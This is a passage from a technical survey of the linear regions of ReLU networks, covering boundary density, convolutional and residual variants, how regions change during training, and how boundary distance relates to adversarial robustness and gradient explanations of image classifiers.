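| 1 | 6.5 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 82 | 0.0061 |
| 784 | 229 | 0.0022 |

If digit images varied along only ten dimensions, the nearest boundary reachable by moving only through digit images would be about nine times as far away as the nearest boundary in the whole input space.

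Tiwari and Konidaris's general bounds do not show this effect. Their density bound is 2N · C_grad · C_bias · C_M, where C_M is the largest norm of the projection onto the tangent directions. An orthogonal projection leaves tangent vectors unchanged and never lengthens any vector, so C_M equals 1 for every surface.

The paper's lower bound on the distance along the surface is again proportional to 1/N, with a constant that depends on curvature. The proof uses a tube around the boundary, as in flat space, but curvature changes the volume of small balls. Where small balls are larger than in flat space, the tube can hold more inputs and the lower bound is smaller, although the paper's main text states the reverse. The correction is tiny when the boundary is close. For example, on a sphere of radius 9, the area of a disc of radius 0.02 differs from that of a flat disc of the same radius by less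 than one part in a million.

To test the theory, Tiwari and Konidaris trained networks with 26 hidden neurons to fit a sine wave along two curves in the plane, a circle and a tractrix (the path of an object dragged on a rope). Both curves had close to 26 regions throughout training. The tractrix had more regions and shorter distances to the nearest boundary, which they attribute partly to C_M and curvature. Neither can be the cause, because C_M is always 1 and a one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature (any short piece can be straightened without stretching). The difference must come from how the curves lie in the plane and how training responds to them.

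A second, more informative test placed the circle in spaces of increasing dimension. Neither the number of regions nor the average distance to the nearest boundary changed much, so for inputs confined to a curve, both depend on the curve rather than on the dimension of the space around it.

They also trained a network on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, with random labels. They used an image generator to produce a path of 100 realistic faces from one portrait to another, and compared it with a straight blend of the two portraits' pixels. The density of regions was lower along the realistic path. Part of the gap may arise simply because blended images have less contrast, which can bring them closer to the origin, where boundaries tend to be denser.

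### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each neuron sees only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter, and one bias. Huchette and colleagues describe this as a special case of an ordinary feedforward network, with many weights set to zero and others forced to be equal. Such weights have no joint probability density, and neither do the biases of two neurons that share a filter, so both violate assumptions of the theorems for fully connected networks.

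The upper bound on boundary area still holds because its proof adds up the neurons one at a time, and each neuron still has a random bias that is independent of the earlier layers. The lower bound on distance holds for the same reason, since adding probabilities does not require the neurons to be independent of each other. However, N must count a filter's neurons at every position, so a 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image adds 676 neurons even though it has only ten parameters.

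The bound on crossing points fails. For example, applying a one-pixel filter to a two-pixel image gives two neurons that switch at x₁ = c and x₂ = c, with the same random c, so their boundaries always cross on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. A small square of side δ centered on the diagonal contains the crossing with probability proportional to δ instead of δ², so no bound on crossings per unit area can hold. The proof of the region count relies on such a bound, but the path argument of Goujon and colleagues does not, because it assumes independence only between layers.

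Local filters also change the boundary density for MNIST, because many patches of a digit image are entirely black. A first-layer neuron on such a patch has nearly the same density as a fully connected neuron at an all-black image, about 550 with a bias standard deviation of 0.001, instead of 1.19. But all the neurons that apply one filter to black patches are equally far from switching, so the extra copies do not bring the nearest boundary closer. The estimate 1/(2ρN), which treats neurons as independent, is therefore much too small for such a network.

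According to Goujon and colleagues, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) shows that convolutional networks have a higher maximum number of regions per parameter than fully connected ones.

### Residual networks

A residual network uses skip connections to add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Huchette and colleagues note that extra units can imitate a skip connection by carrying values through the intermediate layers. These units have fixed weights, so the joint density assumption fails again, and Tseran and Montúfar exclude skip connections from their theorems. The argument for boundary area still works because the network's original neurons keep their own random biases.

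The difficulty is that the gradient grows with depth. Suppose each block, before the addition, preserves the mean square of its input, as He initialization is designed to do. The block's random output is uncorrelated with its input, so adding the two doubles the mean square. After ten blocks, the typical gradient is about 32 times as large, and C_grad grows exponentially with depth. In Goujon and colleagues' bound, ten blocks then count as about 75. Multiplying each of L blocks' outputs by 1/√L before the addition prevents this exponential growth, because the mean square then grows in total by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7.

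Even without this scaling, the actual density does not necessarily grow exponentially. The pre-activations grow along with the gradients, so the number of breakpoints per neuron levels off in fully connected networks with large weights.

### Networks without exact linear regions

Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no linear pieces, so the network's gradient is not constant on any region of input space.

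Once training ends, batch normalization uses fixed averages and is another linear step, so the network remains linear within each region. Layer normalization divides a layer's values by their standard deviation at the current input, so its output is a curved function of the input even where no neuron switches on or off.

Transformers mix information from different positions using attention, which multiplies values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input. These weights usually come from a softmax, which uses exponentials. The ReLUs in a transformer still switch on and off, but even where none of them switches, the output is not a linear function of the input. The sets of inputs that share an activation pattern also need not be convex.

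Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation approximately preserves the linear regions only if the activation's slope changes over a narrow enough range. For softplus, log(1 + e^(βu))/β, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as u goes from −4.6/β to 4.6/β, so each boundary becomes a band. In the running example, half the width of a band is smaller than the average distance to the nearest boundary, 0.0022, only if β exceeds about 1,500. At the usual value of β = 1, the bands are so wide that a typical digit lies inside nearly all of them.

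## Region density and boundary distance during training

Training changes the location of region boundaries more than their number. Region counts over whole lines and planes usually stay within a small factor of their initial values, while region density near the data can fall, rise, or do both in turn. The evidence is experimental, because the theorems on random networks do not establish what happens after training changes the weights.

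### What the theorems leave open

A trained network is still random in the sense that its final weights depend on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The boundary-area formula and the bound on the number of regions both allow weights that depend on each other, so they can apply to trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick consider it reasonable to expect that trained parameters still have the probability densities the formula requires.

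In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick write that there is "no a priori reason" for the constants C_grad and C_bias to stay bounded during training. Training can make gradients steeper, which raises C_grad. It can also make a neuron's bias depend closely on the other parameters, which raises C_bias. If those parameters determined the bias to within a standard deviation of 0.0001, the C_bias in the region bound would be about 4,000, ten times its starting value in these experiments.

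Telgarsky's sawtooth needs steep slopes and precisely placed biases. Hanin and Rolnick argue, without proof, that gradient descent is unlikely to find this combination. They also believe, though they have not checked every detail, that C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks whose training follows the neural tangent kernel, where the weights hardly move.

The initial distribution of the biases does not last long. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.001, a single step can move a bias by its initial standard deviation.

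### Counts and distances on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of several shapes on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching a test accuracy of 95–98%. The number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image fell slightly early in the first epoch and then rose again, but stayed close to its starting value of about N throughout. The number of regions in planes through the origin and two training images changed in the same way.

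The distance to the nearest boundary did the opposite, rising quickly at first and then falling more slowly. It stayed between 0.4/N and 1.5/N across all networks and stages of training. In a network with four layers of 16 neurons, the distribution of distances looked much the same after 20 epochs as before training, with a slight shift toward larger values.

Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network first learns general patterns, which needs only large regions, and then fits individual examples with smaller ones. Growing biases could also contribute to the early expansion, since larger biases increase the distance from a digit to the nearest boundary in untrained networks. Hanin and Rolnick left the effect of training on biases and gradients to future work.

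The distances are better evidence about the regions near the data than the line counts. At initialization, nearly all the breakpoints on these lines lie close to the origin, so many of them could move toward or away from the images without changing the count.

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, studied small balls around individual inputs. Their algorithm goes layer by layer, bounding how far each neuron's value can change within the ball. If C neurons might switch on or off within the ball, it meets at most 2^C regions. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels, and computed the bound every two epochs for 20 epochs.

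The bound around training, test and random images fell for several epochs and then rose. The average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell, as it did for Hanin and Rolnick. The distances matter because the bound can increase without any new regions. It sums absolute values of weights, so it becomes looser as the weights grow. An average of 2^C also depends heavily on a few inputs. For example, ten inputs with C = 10 among 990 with C = 0 give an average of about 11, although 99% of the balls contain a single region.

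Zhu and colleagues also report more regions around training images than around random ones, but training may not be the cause. Random images with pixels spread evenly from black to white are brighter than digits, so they lie farther from the origin, where even an untrained network with small biases has fewer boundaries.

### Memorizing random labels

Ordinary digit classification may not need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick tested a harder task. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorizing them, and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons (N = 96). The number of regions along lines increased only slightly with the share of random labels and always stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

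They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs on random points in the plane with random binary labels. The number of regions in the whole plane rose during training, and it rose more when the network had more to memorize, except on the largest task, which the network essentially failed to learn. In a test with 5,000 points, no learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the starting count. Larger initial weights gave more regions at the same training accuracy but made high accuracy harder to reach.

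In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of test with the same architecture and found a much larger effect. They counted every region that meets the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. These are averages over five runs:

| Random points | Before training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 10,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
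| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

With up to 2,000 randomly labeled points, the number of linear regions rose to between 1.7 and 3.7 times its starting value. With 10,000 points, it fell by 96%, and the network formed no effective boundary between the classes. The network has about 2,250 weights and biases, so the collapse begins roughly when random labels outnumber parameters. A network that cannot memorize random labels can do little better than predict even odds for every input, and a constant function needs only one region. The collapse therefore probably reflects failed training, and need not mean that complex tasks generally reduce the number of regions.

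In both experiments, the count rises when memorization succeeds and stops rising when it fails. But with 5,000 points, Hanin and Rolnick found a small increase, while Qi and colleagues found a large fall. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since a count over the whole plane includes regions far outside the square. Optimization also affects the count. Qi and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, while Hanin and Rolnick used 128. When Qi and colleagues replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, the network trained on 5,000 points still had 962 regions after 10,000 epochs, compared with 452 under Adam.

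The spread between runs is also hard to interpret. Before training, the region counts of the five runs have a standard deviation of at most three. Independently initialized networks of this size would differ by far more, so the runs probably started from nearly the same weights.

Qi and colleagues trained networks with three inputs for only 100 epochs, on 10,000 to 100,000 random points in a cube. With three layers of 32 neurons, the number of linear regions fell from about 12,660 to 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and to 6,163 when trained on 100,000. With three layers of 16, the number started at 868 and rose to 1,281 on 10,000 points but fell to 608 on 100,000.

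They also tested how many linear pieces a trained network can use on a one-dimensional input. They trained networks with three equal layers and up to 192 neurons, the size of the running example, to fit functions with a known number of linear pieces to within 0.02. Fitting 16 pieces took 144 neurons, and no network fitted 24. Even a random network of 192 neurons has about 193 regions on the line, so these networks were limited by how well training could place their breakpoints.

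### Local complexity

The measurements so far count boundaries in one network at a time. For theorems about trained networks, Patel and Montúfar use local complexity (LC), the boundary density of a trained network with slightly noisy biases, averaged over the data. The boundary-area formula gives

LC = Σ over neurons E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ · p_z(z(x)) · 1_z(x) ].

The average is over data points x and the noise. The density p_z is normal, centered on the neuron's trained bias, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. As before, 1_z(x) is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x. Patel and Montúfar estimate LC by computing these three factors at sample points, which is much easier than mapping the regions.

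In the untrained running example, LC hardly depends on σ as long as σ is at most about 0.1. After training, it can depend on σ more strongly. The noise spreads a neuron's boundary over a distance of roughly σ/‖∇z‖, so the same σ blurs the boundary less when the neuron's gradient is larger.

Since p_z is never larger than C_bias = 1/(σ√(2π)), LC is at most C_bias times the neurons' total gradient length, averaged over the data. Patel and Montúfar derive several bounds from this fact.

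One bound links LC to the rank of the features. Near an input, a layer's pre-activations are a linear function of the input, and the rank of that function is the number of independent directions in which they can vary. The local rank is this rank averaged over the data. If a layer has n neurons and local rank r, and stretches no direction by more than a factor of s, its total gradient length is at most s·√(nr) on average. With n = 64 and s fixed, reducing the local rank from 64 to 4 therefore cuts the layer's contribution to the bound by a factor of four.

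The printed theorem is less useful than this because it multiplies by the input dimension and uses the largest gradient of a single neuron instead of s. It fails for layers much wider than the input. For example, with one input and 64 neurons of weight 1 that all switch close to the data, LC is nearly 64·C_bias, but the printed bound allows only a small multiple of C_bias. With 784 inputs and layers of 64 neurons, the printed bound holds, but it is weaker than the simple bound N · C_grad · C_bias unless the average rank is below 1.

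Patel and Montúfar also prove a bound in the other direction, in which a low LC implies a low approximate rank (the number of directions a layer stretches by more than some threshold). This bound is strong only if the pre-activations at typical data points lie within a few multiples of σ of the switching level. At a distance of 5σ, the relevant constant is nearly 300,000 times smaller than C_bias.

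A similar argument links LC to total variation, which here means the average length of the output's gradient over the data. The length of this gradient is at most the total gradient length of any one layer times the Lipschitz constant of the layers after it (the most they can stretch a small change). A low LC therefore limits the total variation, as long as the data lie close enough to the boundaries and the Lipschitz constants stay moderate. LC alone doesn't determine how steep the network is, because multiplying the output weights by ten makes the total variation ten times as large but leaves LC unchanged.

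The last bound involves the representation cost, the smallest parameter norm with which a network of the given shape can compute the same function. A neuron's gradient is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices leading to it, so small weights keep LC low. But the representation cost depends only on the function, while LC also depends on which parameters compute it. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but the neuron's contribution to LC can become up to 100 times as large if the data lie very close to its boundary. The bound as printed therefore cannot hold for all parameters. It makes most sense for networks whose parameter norm is close to this minimum, which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) encourages.

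Patel and Montúfar informally derive a limit on LC late in training that grows like log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. They take the growth of the parameter norm from a theorem about smooth networks, which does not strictly cover ReLU networks. The limit depends only weakly on λ, rising by two thirds when λ is reduced from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. In their experiments, networks with stronger weight decay typically had lower LC.

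### Boundaries leave the data late in training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed networks through far more than 20 epochs of training. Around each data point, they placed pairs of points on opposite sides, at a small distance r along random perpendicular directions. They then counted the neurons that were on for some of these points and off for others. For the first layer, this gives the exact number of boundaries that cut the shape spanned by the points. The count is approximate for later layers and works best when r is small, because the network then distorts the shape less.

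Humayun and colleagues also call their measure local complexity, but it counts boundaries near a point in one fixed network, without noise. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the count around the data fell, rose, and then fell again after about 10,000 training steps. Exact maps of a plane through three training images showed that many boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this region migration. They observed a similar late fall in convolutional networks on color photographs and in transformers. The transformers that learned modular addition used a smooth activation function, so they had no exact linear regions.

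The first two phases match the findings of Hanin and Rolnick and of Zhu and colleagues, and the length of training can explain why neither group saw the third. Training on MNIST for 20 epochs with batches of 128 takes about 9,400 steps and uses each image 20 times. Humayun and colleagues used batches of 200 from only 1,000 images, so by step 10,000 they had trained on each image about 2,000 times.

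Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late drop with their own measure. Their network was the same size and was also trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights twice the usual scale. Total variation fell at the same time. When they trained a network to map one set of normally distributed points to another, local rank and local complexity dropped together. Local rank behaved less simply on other datasets, so a loss of rank is not a general explanation for the drop.

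### Fewer switches within classes, more between them

If boundaries gather between the classes, a path from one class to another should cross more of them after training, and a path within a class should cross fewer. Özkan and Hirsch tested this on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which has 212 malignant and 357 benign samples. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times and trained five networks on each split, each for 300 full-batch steps of Adam. Before and after training, they counted switches along the same segments between test samples. As a control, they also counted switches along segments between random points unrelated to the data.

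These are the average changes for networks with three layers of 64 neurons:

| Segments | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant to malignant | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% | −27.3% |
| Benign to benign | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% | −25.9% |
| Between classes | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% | +15.5% |
| Random points | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% | −9.2% |

The totals changed in the same direction in all 50 networks. With two layers of 64 units, the average number of switches between malignant samples fell from 46 to about 35, while the number between classes rose from 71 to about 84. The same pattern appeared with larger and smaller initial biases and with 100 to 1,000 epochs of training. At the largest bias variance, 1, training mainly added switches between classes rather than removing them within classes.

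In the first layer, boundaries shifted relative to the classes but did not become rarer along random segments, so a general loss of boundaries cannot explain that layer's changes. In later layers, the control count along random segments also fell, but by much less than the counts within classes. Mixing the kinds of segments in one measurement would partly hide the effect, because increases and decreases would cancel. This may be one reason counts along arbitrary lines change so little.

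The timing differs from that of region migration. Özkan and Hirsch saw the gap between the classes widen steadily from the start and nearly level off after 150 to 300 steps, long before the late fall on MNIST. Their task was much easier than MNIST, with two classes and about 400 training samples. They also measured along segments between samples, which mostly run through the space between data points, whereas Humayun and colleagues counted only boundaries very close to a point. All 50 networks used the same dataset, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to other tasks.

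### Training without labels

The training objective can affect the number of regions as much as the architecture does. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same encoder with seven methods for 100 epochs and counted the regions in part of a plane through three images. Three of the methods use labels. The other four (SimCLR, MoCo, SimSiam and BYOL) are self-supervised, meaning they learn by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same image. SimCLR and MoCo also push the outputs for different images apart.

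| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (labels) | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (labels) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon (labels) | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
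| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. The difference is smaller when the networks are compared at nearly equal accuracy. On MNIST, the supervised method SupCon had about 7,200 regions at 83.7% accuracy, 1.7 times as many as SimCLR had at 83.5%. MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR and was much less accurate, so methods with fewer regions were not always less accurate. The methods used different learning rates, and MoCo used smaller batches.

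They also report that, on MNIST, the regions of self-supervised networks were on average 2.4 times as large. This is nearly the same finding, because the average area is the area of the window divided by the number of regions.

SupCon's region count on MNIST rose by 137% in the first ten epochs, whereas Hanin and Rolnick's count fell slightly early in training. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions over infinite planes through the origin, while the SupCon count covered a window around three images. Such a window can gain regions when boundaries move into it from elsewhere, even if the total stays the same. The loss functions also differ, so the comparison does not show whether the loss or the area counted matters more.

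In one case, a drop in the region count gave an early warning of failure. Without its prediction head, SimSiam tends to collapse, giving nearly the same output for every image. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed it, only about 5% of the initial regions remained after roughly 150 steps. The spread of the outputs, a common test for collapse, did not begin to decline steadily until step 400.

### Batch normalization keeps boundaries near the data

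Batch normalization changes where boundaries can go. For each neuron, it subtracts the average pre-activation over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. If c is the average input to the layer over the batch, the neuron switches where

w·(h − c) = −(β/γ) · (standard deviation of w·h over the batch),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The neuron's original bias has dropped out. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, use this equation to determine which boundaries cut a small cube around the center of the batch. If the cube extends a distance r from c in every coordinate, a boundary cuts it when the right-hand side is smaller in absolute value than r times the sum of the absolute weights.

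For example, suppose w = (1, 1) and the two coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1. If β/γ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.14 in absolute value, so the boundary cuts every square with r above 0.07, wherever the batch lies. Without batch normalization, a large enough bias can move any boundary out of the square.

Batch normalization starts training with β = 0 and γ = 1, so every first-layer boundary initially passes through the center of the batch. With two inputs and 64 first-layer neurons, the boundaries are 64 lines through one point, which make only 128 regions. Once training makes β/γ differ slightly between neurons, the lines cross at 2,016 separate points and make 2,081 regions. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that, in two dimensions, most of the extra regions under batch normalization come from crossings inside the window. They also found that, in networks trained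 on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, boundaries cut windows around the data more often with batch normalization than without it.

In an untrained network with small biases and no normalization, the region boundaries meet near the origin. Batch normalization moves the point where the first layer's boundaries meet to the average image. Digit images are closer to this average than to the origin in mean squared distance, so they start training with more first-layer boundaries nearby.

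Batch normalization may also prevent boundaries from moving away from the data later in training. Humayun and colleagues found no grokking, their term for late gains in accuracy or robustness, in networks with batch normalization, and saw region migration in networks without it. A boundary can still move away if β/γ becomes large, but changing the bias alone has no effect because subtracting the next batch's mean cancels the change.

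## What boundary distance says about robustness and local linear explanations

Inside an input's region, the gradient of the output describes exactly how each input coordinate affects the output. In a network with thousands of neurons, a region rarely contains more than one image. The same linear function can remain a good approximation hundreds of times farther from the input than the nearest region boundary, and the nearest change of class is usually much farther away than that boundary.

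### How far an exact explanation reaches

At the point (−1.5, 2.2), which is 0.21 from the nearest boundary, the toy network's output h₄ is −x − 1, which depends only on x. Across that boundary the output is y − 2, which depends only on y. The two formulas agree on the boundary, but moving the input slightly more than 0.21 can change a gradient-based explanation from one that credits only x to one that credits only y.

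In larger networks, each exact linear explanation applies to a very small part of the input space. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary fully connected network on MNIST and found that its 10,000 test images lay in 10,000 different regions. The median distance to the nearest boundary was 0.0006, less than a sixth of the difference between adjacent gray levels in a single pixel.

The next table compares the estimated boundary distance for an untrained network of 10,000 neurons, 0.000042, with three changes to a typical digit. The last two changes have the sizes Croce and colleagues use to test robustness on MNIST, which are a total length of 0.3 and up to 0.1 in every pixel. The network's biases are very small, and the changes are in random directions.

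| Change to the image | Length | Multiple of the mean distance to the nearest boundary | Average number of boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by one gray level | 0.0039 | 93 | 1.3 |
| Many pixels, total length 0.3 | 0.3 | 7,100 | 100 |
| Every pixel by 0.1, up or down | 2.8 | 67,000 | about 900 |

An attacker can choose the direction of a perturbation, so many more boundaries are within reach than along a random direction. About 63% of first-layer neurons have their boundary within 0.3 of the digit.

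### How much the slope changes at a boundary

When a neuron switches on, the gradient of the output gains the term s·∇z, where ∇z is the neuron's own gradient and s is the slope of the network's output with respect to the neuron's output. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, about n/2 neurons are on, and each contributes one such term. The terms point in nearly unrelated directions, so the squared length of the whole gradient is about n/2 times that of one term. Switching one neuron therefore changes the gradient by a fraction of about

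√(2/n)

of its length. Under He initialization, the typical sizes of s and ∇z are the same in every layer of width n, so this estimate also holds for deep networks. It depends on the width of the layers, not on the total number of neurons. In the running example, with layers of 64, one switch changes the gradient by about 18% and turns it by about 10 degrees. With layers of 1,000, the change is 4.5% and the turn is less than 3 degrees.

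Widening a network brings boundaries closer together but reduces the effect of crossing each one. If K neurons switch in a layer of width n, their contributions add up like steps in random directions, giving a total change of about √(2K/n). Doubling the width doubles K for the same movement of the input, so the total change stays the same.

We can turn this into a distance. With small biases, moving the input through an angle θ, as seen from the origin, switches a share of about θ/π of the neurons in each layer. For a wide untrained network with L hidden layers, the squared relative change in the gradient is then approximately

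2 · [1 − (1 − θ/π)^L].

At a typical MNIST digit, this gives the following distances in a random direction:

| Hidden layers | Gradient has changed by 10% | Gradient has changed by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.39 |

In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, an input must move about 350 times the distance to the nearest boundary before the gradient changes by 10%. Moving the input a distance of 0.3 in a random direction changes the gradient by about 44%. The distance over which a local explanation stays approximately accurate shrinks with depth but hardly depends on width once the layers are wide.

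This calculation does not cover trained networks. Training can make a few neurons much more important than the rest, and crossing their boundaries would then change the slope by more than √(2/n). An attacker can also look for a direction in which the gradient changes unusually fast.

### Boundary distance as a bound on robustness

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the typical distance to a region boundary is a heuristic lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. They reason that two inputs closer together than this distance probably share a region, so the network is unlikely to classify them differently.

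A network can assign different classes to two inputs in the same linear region. A linear classifier, for example, has only one region, so every input's distance to the nearest region boundary is infinite, yet an input can lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary.

Croce and colleagues make the bound rigorous by using a second distance. Let d_B be the distance from an input to its region boundary, and let d_D be the distance at which another class would first tie with the predicted one if the region's linear function applied everywhere. The smaller of the two is always a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If d_B is smaller, no change shorter than d_B can alter the predicted class. If d_D is smaller, the linear function still applies where the classes tie, so d_D is exactly that distance.

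For ordinarily trained networks, d_B is almost always the smaller of the two distances. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and images of clothing, Croce and colleagues could determine the exact adversarial distance for at most 1.12% of the test images, and for 0.02% of the digits with fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic is therefore nearly always correct as a lower bound for these networks.

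The distance to the nearest region boundary is far too low as an estimate of how much an input must change to alter its predicted class. One of the networks that Croce and colleagues trained on MNIST had a single layer of 1,024 neurons. If Hanin and Rolnick's measured range of 0.4/N to 1.5/N holds for this network, the nearest boundary is on average between 0.0004 and 0.0015 from an input. A strong attack needed an average change of 0.98 to alter the class. Attacks can miss the smallest change that works, but a certification method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter gives a proven lower bound of 0.34 on the average, more than 200 times the estimated distance to the boundary.

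Small input changes can also substantially alter a gradient-based explanation without changing the predicted class. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. For each of 1,024 test images, they searched for the change of at most 8/256 per color value that most distorted the gradient. They used a genetic algorithm because the gradient is constant within each region, which leaves an ordinary optimizer no direction to follow. Only 42 of the 1,024 altered images changed class, though an attack designed to change the class would succeed more often.

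### Counting regions and measuring nonlinearity

If neighboring regions have almost the same slope, the number of regions is a poor measure of how curved the function is. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) found evidence of this redundancy. They clustered the linear functions of different regions and could still preserve much of the networks' performance.

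Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested region density on larger networks. They trained an 8-layer convolutional network (VGG8) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) on CIFAR-10. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a training image to copies shifted by up to four pixels. From each point, their algorithm calculates how far along the path each neuron would switch, then moves to the nearest switch. This finds all regions longer than a tiny minimum step, whereas sampling at evenly spaced points can miss small ones. A VGG8 path crossed very roughly 78,000 regions.

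For comparison, they measured absolute deviation, the area between the network's output along each segment of the path and a straight line joining the output's values at the segment's ends. A single tall peak adds much more deviation than a thousand slight kinks that stay close to the line, which add almost none.

Replacing between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, to make the task harder, increased absolute deviation on at least 99% of the paths for both networks at every noise level. Region density moved in opposite directions in the two networks, rising on 78–100% of the paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8. The rank correlation between density and deviation across paths was between −0.15 and 0.27, so paths through more regions were not reliably more nonlinear.

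In a second experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s of eight widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. As width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak at the width where the network could just fit every training label, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Absolute deviation also peaked at that width and then fell. Region density rose throughout, so the widest networks had the most regions, but those regions were more alike, which fits the estimate that each switch matters less in a wider layer.

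These results are good evidence against using region density alone to compare trained networks. They are weaker evidence for using absolute deviation, which doubles if all the outputs double, even though the boundaries and predictions stay the same. The networks with noisy labels were trained until they fitted every label, while the others stopped at a fixed training loss, so larger outputs may explain part of the increase. Gamba and colleagues intended the measure as a contrast to density, not as a new predictor of generalization.

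### Training for larger regions

The boundary distance is a formula in the weights, so training can increase it directly. Croce and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss. One applies when d_B is below a chosen target, and the other when d_D is below a target or the prediction is wrong. They average each penalty over several of the closest hyperplanes because moving only the closest one is slow. For the region boundary, they start with the closest 10% of neurons and gradually reduce this to 2%.

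With this training, the network with one layer of 1,024 neurons stayed within one region and one class up to an average distance of 0.22 from an MNIST test image. That distance is equivalent to changing one pixel by 56 gray levels, and is at least 150 times the estimated boundary distance after ordinary training. The test error was 1.51%, compared with 1.59% for ordinary training. Checking up to five neighboring regions raised the guaranteed distance to 0.29, because the class usually did not change just beyond the nearest boundary. On traffic signs, the corresponding network reached 0.69, and d_D gave the exact adversarial distance for 99.97% of the test images. The gains were smaller for convolutional networks.

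Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the penalty on d_D, which shows what enlarging the regions adds. The table gives the average distance within which Wong and Kolter's method could prove the class stays the same, and the average distance at which an attack changed it.

| Data and hidden layers | Proven, both penalties | Proven, d_D only | Attack, both penalties | Attack, d_D only |
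|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Digits, 10 layers | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Clothing, 1 layer | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Clothing, 10 layers | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

Enlarging the regions increased the proven distance in all six cases but the attack distance in only three, so larger regions make robustness easier to prove but do not reliably make the network harder to attack. Proofs become easier because certification methods lose precision or slow down when many neurons might switch near an input. For a convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, an exact solver limited to two minutes per image ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and settled almost none of them. When the network was trained with both penalties,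 the solver took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

Lee and colleagues wanted stable gradients rather than stable classes, so their method does not use d_D. Maximizing the smallest ratio |z|/‖∇z‖ directly is difficult, because the ratio jumps around and can become infinite. But rescaling a neuron's weights and bias without altering the network's output also leaves the ratio unchanged, so they can ask for |z| to be at least 1 and make ‖∇z‖ small. Their penalty for each neuron is

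‖∇z‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|),

where C sets the balance between the two goals. In the MNIST experiments, averaging this over all neurons worked best.

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the nearest boundary | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
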